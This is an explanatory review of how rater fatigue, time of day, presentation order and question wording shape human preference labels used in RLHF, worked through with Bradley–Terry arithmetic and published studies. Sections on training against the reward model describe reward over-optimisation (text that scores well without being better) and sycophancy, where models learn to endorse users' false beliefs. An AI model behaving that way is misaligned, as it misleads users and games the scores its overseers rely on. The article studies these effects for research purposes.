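# How annotator fatigue, time of day and task wording affect human preference labels used in language-model training

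## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label records that a person judged one response from a language model to be better than another, and sometimes how much better. Companies that build chatbots pay or recruit people to give these labels, then train their models on the labels. These people are called raters, annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it relies on most people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

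Training treats a preference label as evidence about two pieces of text, but the label may also reflect the circumstances in which the rater chose it, such as how long they had been working, how the instructions were worded and which examples they had just read. Whether these circumstances matter for the finished model depends partly on how much they influence raters and partly on how the labels are used afterwards.

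### From a click to a dataset

In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks a chatbot why a loaf of bread did not rise. Response A takes three sentences to name old yeast and a cold kitchen as the most likely causes and explain how to test yeast in warm water. Response B is four times as long, has a friendly tone, and sets out six causes in a tidy list, but it wrongly recommends activating the yeast with boiling water, which kills it. The instruction on the rater's screen is to choose the more helpful and honest response. A rater who notices the error chooses A, but one who skims the list or takes "helpful" to mean thorough may well choose B.

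*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference labels. Raters typed a message, chose between two responses, and continued the conversation from the one they chose, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. They could also mark how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest mark and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and had to choose the *more harmful* response, so a label from this project can't be interpreted without knowing which instruction the rater was given. At one stage, roughly twenty prolific raters produced about 80% of the data, which gave a few people's habits a lot of weight.

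For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and a rater who puts the best response last gets eight of them wrong. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples) because pairs from the same ranking were closely correlated. They therefore kept the pairs from each ranking together during training.

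### The reward model

Raters can judge only a tiny share of the responses a language model might produce. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to take in a prompt and a response and give back a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. If Response A has the score $r_A$ and Response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

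$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If bread response A scores 1.2 and bread response B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.45, or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to raters' choices. For each label, the reward model's current scores imply a probability for the rater's choice, and training adjusts the model to raise that probability. The less likely the choice, the larger the adjustment. With the scores above, a click on A widens the gap between the two scores with a weight of 0.31 (one minus 0.69), while a click on B narrows it with a weight of 0.69. A careless, wrong label on a clear-cut pair therefore causes a larger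 adjustment than a careful, correct one.

The formula has no term for the rater, the time of day or the wording of the instruction, so training can only attribute a rater's choice to the text of the two responses, whatever influenced it. Random errors shrink as more labels are averaged, but systematic errors, which go in the same direction across many labels, remain in the scores.

### Training against the score

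In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

A language model trained against a reward model may end up producing text that scores well without being any better. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their labels in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two sets of scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the check model's scores fell behind.

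Developers restrain this with a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for what to write have changed since the stage began, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed under 100, the penalty was less than 0.1 points of score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.1-point advantage raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. Such a penalty limits how far the model moves, but it cannot distinguish a score that reflects good answers from one that reflects hurried raters' taste for long lists.

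Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses the same labels, including any errors in them.

### What human labels are still for

Much of today's training does not use human raters. In AI feedback, another language model compares the responses. With automatically checkable rewards, a program confirms that a mathematical answer is right or that code passes its tests. Developers still want human preferences mostly for questions that neither method settles, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics (written scoring checklists) as the two dominant kinds of supervision where no automatic check exists. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, reports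 that training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications for model behavior, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". One reason, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that AI judges can be biased or overconfident, so many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not publicly known.

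Human labels also influence models indirectly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a scoring checklist for each research question, rewarding it when the checklist gave the top score to the report that human experts preferred. They then used the checklists to provide the reward for training another model to write reports. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that when developers validate an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with humans, those humans are also raters. Bias in the original labels could carry over in either case.

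### Agreement and consistency

Raters often disagree about the same pair. The simplest measure, agreement between raters, is the percentage of cases in which two of them give the same label. Percentages flatter, though, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time on a two-way choice. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

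$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lv and colleagues had at least three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance at 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.428, which is the value they report. It was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

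Correcting for chance can sharply lower measured agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which did not study preferences, three experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations, but their kappa was only 0.067 because almost all the labels were "correct" and chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had supplied none, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% for Anthropic's data that year, but they measured agreement between the company's researchers and its raters, on about 320 examples that they suspected were a poor sample. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's raters were worse than OpenAI's.

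Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs the raters see. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Filtering the labels also raises measured agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, of 0.890 for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset. They calculated it after keeping only the three labels per item that agreed best and discarding items where even those were far apart.

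Consistency within a rater is how often one rater gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. Agreement between raters does not measure it. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement is what we would expect if all raters held identical views and each chose the wrong response by mistake on 16% of pairs. We would also expect it if nobody made mistakes and 16% of raters sincerely disagreed with the rest on every pair. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because they would repeat their labels only about 73% of the time in the first and every time in the second.

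### Four ways for circumstances to reach a label

Fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy that comes from continued work. For example, a rater late in a session might skim Response B and miss the boiling water.

Time of day and bodily state cover the hour, sleep, hunger and chronotype (whether a person tends to be most alert early or late in the day). All of these can differ between two raters who have just started work.

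Wording and format are properties of the question. A wording effect is a change in the label caused by how the instruction is phrased, and a format effect is a change caused by the type of answer requested, such as a score for each response instead of a choice between them.

Order affects preference labels in two ways. Position effects come from showing one response first or on a particular side. Sequence effects come from the items the annotator judged earlier or from an item's place in the session.

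In practice, fatigue, time of day and the influence of earlier items occur together. A label given at the end of an afternoon comes from a rater who has worked for hours and already judged many items. Lambert raises a more basic concern in *Lecture 8*, that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, so there may be no fixed preference against which to judge a label.

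### What the datasets record

To separate these influences in existing labels, researchers need to know who labelled what, when, and in which order. Public datasets rarely include all of this information. PyTorch, a widely used software library, supports a processed copy of Anthropic's helpfulness data with one column for the "chosen" response and another for the "rejected" one. These columns are enough to train a reward model, but they do not show which response the rater saw first. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the numbering of the two responses and records preference strength from −3 to 3.

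Datasets include rater identities even less consistently. Jha looked for datasets in which different groups of people had labelled the same items and found few that kept individual labels. HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's earlier release, provides averaged scores without rater identities. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from many countries, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref is more useful because it has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, though they used a five-point scale, which allows more disagreement than a simple choice between responses.

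The best records of timing and sequence come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its operators, LMSYS (2023), released 33,000 conversations with an anonymised user identity and a timestamp for each vote. A later release of 140,000 conversations by LMArena (2025), the site's successor, includes which side each model appeared on, a session identifier and each vote's position in its session. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. The winning answer becomes part of the conversation that the next two models continue, so differences between earlier and later votes can't be attributed to fatigue alone. The voters are also visitors asking their own questions, rather than paid annotators working shifts.

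Some datasets record how long a rater took. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use response times to help estimate how strong a preference is, because people tend to answer faster when they are surer. They warn that response times are a noisy measure, since they also vary with the rater's usual speed and the difficulty of the task. A slow response could mean that the options were close or that the rater was tired.

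The published field lists for the two Arena releases include nothing on raters' sleep, meals, breaks or hours already worked. A rater's local time can be worked out from a timestamp only if the dataset also records where the rater was. Wang and colleagues drew their raters from 77 countries and regions, so the same moment is morning for some of them and the middle of the night for others.

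## Which rating errors average out and which do not

In a very large preference dataset, errors from raters who guess or lose concentration largely average out, although this takes extra labels. A habit of choosing whichever response comes first averages out only if the developer balances the order of the responses. Errors do not average out when something makes raters favour one kind of response wherever it appears, because collecting more labels only measures that bias more precisely.

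The reasons are easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 0 for 50%, about 0.41 for 60% and 0.8 for 69%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers Response A to Response B are A's score minus B's. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

### Guessing and lost sensitivity

A tired rater may stop reading some of the items and guess, or may read everything but notice less. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set out two formulas from earlier research on crowd rankings that fit these cases. With $\Delta$ for the difference in score,

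$$P_{\text{guessing}} = q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad P_{\text{less sensitive}} = \sigma(\alpha\Delta)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the rater reports the label the Bradley–Terry model would produce rather than its opposite. A rater who guesses at random on a fifth of the items has a $q$ of 0.9, because half of the guesses match the model's label. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 1 for an ordinary rater and 0 for one whose choices are unrelated to quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the same kind of multiplier to simulate imperfect human labelling.

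In the bread example, guessing on a fifth of the items lowers the chance of choosing the better response from 69% to 65%, and halving the rater's sensitivity lowers it to 60%. On a very easy pair, with a difference of 6, the ordinary rater is right 99.8% of the time, the guesser 90% and the less sensitive rater 95%. So guessing causes errors even on very easy pairs, while lost sensitivity mainly causes errors on close calls.

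Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, measured guessing and noise in judgment separately in an experiment that did not involve preferences. Participants saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged whether they came from the rarer of two overlapping distributions. Participants lapsed into guessing more often in the last four minutes than in the first four, but their estimates on the attentive trials became less noisy. The two changes partly offset each other, and the effect on the answers was modest. A short task with numbers is poor evidence of how much raters decline over hours of reading, but it shows that guessing can increase without any loss of sensitivity.

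As the session went on, participants who guessed also became more likely to guess "no", which was usually correct because targets were rare. Guesses are therefore not necessarily random. In preference labeling, a tired rater who always clicks the left-hand response produces a position effect, while one who always clicks the longer response systematically shifts the labels toward longer responses.

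If guesses are equally likely to favour either response, both kinds of tiredness move the probability of choosing the better response towards one half without crossing it, so annotators are still more likely to choose that response. But a developer needs about four times as many labels to identify the better response with the same confidence when annotators choose it 60% of the time rather than 69%.

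*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined random noise at scale, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by the large one. In one condition they drew each label at random from its Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable result still rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, though the fit was looser than without noise. The researchers suggest that it takes more samples for the noise to average out. But the curve is very flat, so if lost sensitivity made 300,000 labels only as informative as 75,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would fall by about 6%.

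Extra labels do not restore the size of the difference. With unlimited labels from raters at half sensitivity, a reward model would learn a gap of 0.4 between the bread responses instead of 0.8. If every rater were equally affected, all the gaps would halve and the ranking would stay the same. This would have the same effect on the later training stage as doubling the penalty $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model. If raters lost sensitivity mainly on long technical answers, the reward model would give too little weight to quality, particularly in those answers.

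A negative $\alpha$ describes a rater who tends to choose the worse response, perhaps after misreading the instruction. More labels from this rater add more error. Hosseini and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ for each rater during training, so that the model can reverse such labels instead of discarding them. They tested this on simulated control tasks, not language models. The method requires a record of which rater gave each label, and it depends on most raters being reliable.

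### A bonus for one slot

In a taste test, people may prefer a food simply because they tried it first, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out. Statisticians treat this like home advantage in sport. In the version described in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), the log-odds are the difference in merit plus a constant $\gamma$ for the home side. For a response that appears first, that gives

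$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B + \gamma$$

and when A appears second, the $\gamma$ counts against it.

Suppose raters would prefer response A to response B 60% of the time if position had no influence, and that appearing first adds 0.1 to a response's log-odds of being chosen (an illustrative value, not a measured one). The log-odds for A are 0.405 without this bonus, 0.505 when A comes first and 0.305 when it comes second. The last two correspond to preference rates of 62.4% and 57.6%. If each order accounts for half of the labels, the average is 59.98%, almost exactly the true rate. If A always comes first, the average is 62.4%, and collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise but does not remove the error.

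The reward model's only input is the text, so it learns to add the bonus to whatever features distinguish the responses that came first. A developer who always puts the new model's response first would therefore give that model's style an undeserved 0.1 points.

Balancing works less well when the bonus is large. With a bonus of 1, the two preferences are 80.3% and 35.6%, which average 57.9%. The favourite is still correct, but its lead is smaller, much as it would be with a less sensitive rater.

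Balancing the order also works less well when the bonus for coming first depends on which response gets it. Suppose raters would prefer A 60% of the time without any bonus, and coming first adds 0.3 to the log-odds for A but only 0.1 for B, perhaps because a long response looks more impressive before the rater has read a short one. Balanced order then gives 62.3% instead of 60%. Sports models can allow for this by treating each team as two competitors, one at home and one away. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) allows the advantage to grow with the players' strength in a model of tournament chess. The chess result doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, but it is a reason to treat a constant bonus as a simplification.

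### A shift towards one kind of response

A systematic shift depends on the content of a response, so swapping the positions of the two responses does not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace such a shift from the labels to the finished model. The shift they study comes from the rater's state (mood, attention and emotional control while working), but the arithmetic would be the same for a shift with any other cause.

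Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters prefer a certain response in their normal state. In an altered state the probability is $p_0 + \delta$. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, the average is

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%. The formula does not depend on the number of labels, so a larger dataset does not reduce this 3-point error. The shift $\delta$ may vary with the prompt, and should be close to zero when the rater's state does not affect the choice.

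A reward model that fits the 53% exactly has to give the favoured response a higher score, by

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

The same 3-point shift changes the score difference more where raters already favor one response. To go from 80% to 83%, the score difference must increase by 0.20.

Reinforcement learning then acts on the scores. In the ideal case, the trained model writes each response with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$. An extra score of $\Delta r$ therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured response, relative to the other one, by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. Take two responses that the model would otherwise be equally likely to write:

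- With $\lambda = 1$, the factor is $e^{0.12}$, or 1.13. The model writes the favoured response 53% of the time, which just reproduces the lean in the labels.
- With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3, and the favoured response comes up 77% of the time.

With the $\lambda$ of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the formula would give a factor of $e^{120}$. This is absurd as a forecast because the formula describes a fully optimised model, and real training stops far short of that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the actual change also depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how the scores vary across the model's possible responses.

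Simulations with altered labels have produced conflicting results on whether systematic errors do more harm than random ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that systematic errors are more harmful, while *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that heavy random noise hurt a reward model but systematic calibration errors barely did. The results may differ partly because some systematic errors cancel. If a rater scores every response two points too high, the difference between any two scores stays the same.

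### Raters who share their conditions

Raters often work in groups, for the same contractor, on the same shifts and with the same kind of material. If their states rise and fall together, their labels contain less independent information than the headcount suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of $n$ raters, one label from each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between raters in the same group,

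$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, so the raters' average is as precise as that of about 48 independent raters (1,000 divided by 20.9). With a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number drops to about 25.

This correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but does not cause it, since the shift is $f\delta$ whether $\rho$ is 0 or 0.2. For a preference near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with the equivalent of 48. The shift is nearly two standard errors in the first case but less than half of one in the second, so a developer could easily miss it.

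Low precision can still harm a single training run. An average that is off by 7 points because of which groups happened to be chosen would affect the reward model just as a real 7-point lean would, even though the next set of groups might be off in the other direction.

Adding raters to the same groups hardly raises the effective number. If the five groups grow from 200 raters to 2,000 each, the total rises to 10,000 but the effective number only goes from 48 to 50. Adding 45 more groups of 200 instead would give the same total but raise the effective number to about 478. These figures depend heavily on $\rho$, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured it among preference raters.

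### The distress hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under sustained psychological distress may come to favour responses that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror them, and dwell on them at length before turning to advice. Suppose a user writes that her father died last week and she cannot sleep. One response only tells her that everything she feels is right. Another offers sympathy, asks how long she has had trouble sleeping, and suggests whom she might talk to. On this hypothesis, a strained rater would choose the first response more often than the same person would when calmer.

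Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Contractors may move workers between moderating violent or abusive material and comparing responses, and strain from the first job could carry over into the second. The prompts in the preference task may also concern self-harm, abuse or crisis. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. The idea that strain would make annotators prefer validating responses is based on psychological theories about how people use their feelings as information and seek closeness when distressed.

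The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the total time they have spent exposed to distressing content.
2. Trained models show the pattern most strongly on prompts about trauma, loneliness and attachment, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts and resemble one another on neutral ones.
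4. On prompts from distressed users, affected models have a higher ratio of validation to redirection (advice, resources or problem-solving) than models trained under standard conditions.
5. On prompts that fall between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive engagement and away from formulaic refusals.

The hypothesis is untested, and the values of $f$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ are illustrative, not measured. Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern what models write, which has many possible causes. The paper compares its predictions with those for a model that developers have made warmer on every kind of prompt, but this is an easy alternative to rule out. A company could deliberately train its model to be especially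 warm with distressed users, and that model would match the second prediction whatever state the raters had been in. The paper acknowledges that its proposed audit of model outputs could find the pattern without tracing it to raters.

### When training amplifies a lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about when a bias in the labels grows during training. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. In the ideal case, training changes the share of endorsing responses by

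$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance runs over the responses the starting model would write, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the same responses. (The authors use $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$.) Since $Z$ is always positive, sycophancy increases exactly when endorsing responses tend to have the larger values of $e^{r/\lambda}$. The proof works for other behaviours too, so $g$ could equally mark unconditional validation or a long tidy list.

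How common the behaviour becomes depends on how common it was at the start. Suppose that endorsing responses score 0.12 higher than corrections, that the scores do not otherwise vary, and that $\lambda$ is 0.1. A model that initially endorsed the false belief 30% of the time would end up endorsing it 59% of the time, but one that started at 1% would only reach 3%.

With light training, the condition simplifies, and sycophancy rises if endorsing responses have a higher mean score than corrections. Shapira and colleagues relate this gap to rater preferences. When the Bradley–Terry model fits those preferences exactly, endorsing responses get the higher mean score if raters' *log-odds* of preferring them, averaged across all pairs that match an endorsing response with a correction, are positive.

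A reward model can score endorsement lower even when raters choose it slightly more often than not, provided they firmly reject it in the worst cases. Suppose raters choose the endorsing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is grossly wrong. Overall, they choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.405 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, which average about −0.09, so the reward model scores endorsement lower.

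Heavy training can reverse the direction of the change, because $e^{r/\lambda}$ gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose every endorsing response scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. Endorsement has the higher average, and it becomes more common under light training ($\lambda = 10$). Under heavy training ($\lambda = 1$), it becomes rarer because the few corrections that score 5 get so much weight.

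The researchers tested how often the condition holds by using publicly available reward models to score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. The endorsing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated many responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. The experiment concerns agreement with users and did not measure the raters' state.

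Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also labels the responses, because a rater who holds the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt is likely to prefer a response that confirms it. Anthropic's raters in 2022 both wrote the prompts and labeled the responses.

### What unlimited labels would teach a reward model

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue against treating raters' inconsistency as noise by default. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. They object to giving the same treatment to answers from people who have no preference, or to answers that change with the wording or the order of presentation. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, which are not preference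 labels, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. If those raters had only been noisier, removing them should have changed far fewer verdicts, mostly close ones. However, removing people also changes whose opinions are in the sample, so some of the difference may be sincere disagreement.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. One of their examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week. They prove that, with unlimited labels, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how often each would win against the alternatives, averaged over the hidden contexts. This ranking, which voting theorists call the Borda count, does not account for how much better the winner was.

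In the bread example, suppose that 40% of the labels come from rested raters, who notice the boiling water and would rate Response A at 10 and Response B at 0. The other 60% come from tired raters, who miss the error and slightly prefer the tidy list, rating A at 4 and B at 5. A's average rating is 6.4 and B's is only 3, but B wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same mix would produce the same ranking. Response A would rank higher only if rested raters supplied more than half of the labels.

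## Experiments on wording and question format

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question can change the answers. In a well-known example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should *forbid* cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should *allow* them, even though forbidding and not allowing are the same policy. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, use this example to explain why they expected similar effects in data labelling. They add that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. This is a concern for preference labels because developers mostly want them for questions that facts can't settle.

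One cause is satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer to save effort. Some survey respondents go further and give wrong answers to shorten the questionnaire, and raters could do the same. If a labelling tool demands a written explanation for every "much better" but not for "slightly better", we should expect raters to choose "much better" less often, regardless of how the responses compare.

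Another cause is that people often have no stored preference, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues review the classic evidence. People choose differently when told about a 90% survival rate than when told about a 10% mortality rate. They sometimes choose option A over option B but score B higher when rating each separately. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey also shifts the answers sharply, which suggests that some people only gave an opinion because the question required one. Paying raters to take more care might reduce satisficing, but a careful rater with no existing preference still has to construct one.

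### Two questions in five layouts

Kern and colleagues tested the effect of layout on how raters labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. These are classification labels, not preference labels, because the rater checks one text against a definition instead of comparing two. The researchers recruited 917 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All the raters read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and in each layout every tweet received three labels for hate speech and three for offensive language.

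| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

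The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They offer several explanations that their data cannot separate. Raters may have saved effort by ticking only one box when both applied, or favoured the hate speech box because it came first. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have made them exaggerate the difference. The tutorial may have contributed, because it defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, although it also said that a tweet could contain both. The researchers write that they should have included a version of the screen with the options reversed.

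The order of the two questions had a much larger effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they answered that question first and 39.3% when they answered it second. In the newer experiment, the same change of order (the second and third rows of the table) changed the share by only 1.4 percentage points. The effect was in the same direction in both experiments but differed so much in size that a developer could not safely use the result of one to correct the labels in another dataset. The same change of order hardly affected the share of tweets labelled offensive in either experiment. Order did matter when raters went through all the tweets twice. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second, a statistically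 significant difference.

Kern and colleagues also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and measured agreement between layouts with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Differences between raters explain some of this low agreement, because each layout had its own raters, and two sets of three people would often disagree even if they saw identical screens. The researchers didn't run any layout twice with new raters, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the raters.

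### What the trained models learned

The same researchers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind today's chatbots, on the labels from each layout. They trained each model on 2,250 of the tweets, tested it on the other 750, and repeated each training run ten times. Some layouts' test labels were harder for models to predict in general, even for models trained on the same layout. If each layout had simply taught the model its own standard, models should have done best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, but they did not.

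For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), at 77.2% on test labels from all layouts combined. The other models scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%. These differences are small, but they do not measure how often the models disagreed about particular tweets.

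For offensive language, agreement among the four layouts that asked the questions on separate screens was 0.70 to 0.74 for the raters' majority labels and 0.86 to 0.90 for the trained models' predictions. Training evidently smoothed out much of the disagreement between different groups of raters. Agreement between the single-screen layout and the other four was 0.63 to 0.66 for the labels and only 0.68 to 0.75 for the predictions. We would expect this pattern if the differences among the separate-screen layouts were mostly random noise, while the single screen also caused a systematic shift that the model learned.

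Boredom or fatigue during the second pass could also explain the results from the layouts in which raters went through all the tweets twice. Kern and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

### Scores against choices

Developers can ask raters which of two responses is better, or have them score each response and infer the preference from the scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students in a graduate computer science course do both. The 720 items, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, came from the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022. The students scored each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, and with the items reshuffled, they chose between the two responses or said that neither was better. The instructions asked about "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined.

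A rater's scores and choices agreed on 60% of items. They favored opposite responses on 12%, and on the remaining 28% only one format produced a tie. Weighted kappa was 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because nobody scored the same responses twice or made the same choices twice. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. As a rough comparison, two different people using the same format agreed 59% of the time on choices and 54% on scores. By that measure, changing the format altered labels about as much as changing the rater did.

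The experiment also gave little support to the common belief that choices are more reliable than scores. Weighted kappa between raters was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for preferences derived from scores. By contrast, in a small study with eight raters, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found that raters were faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them. The results may differ because raters judge captions mainly on how well they match the picture, while choosing between chatbot answers can require weighing accuracy against clarity. Neither study tested this explanation.

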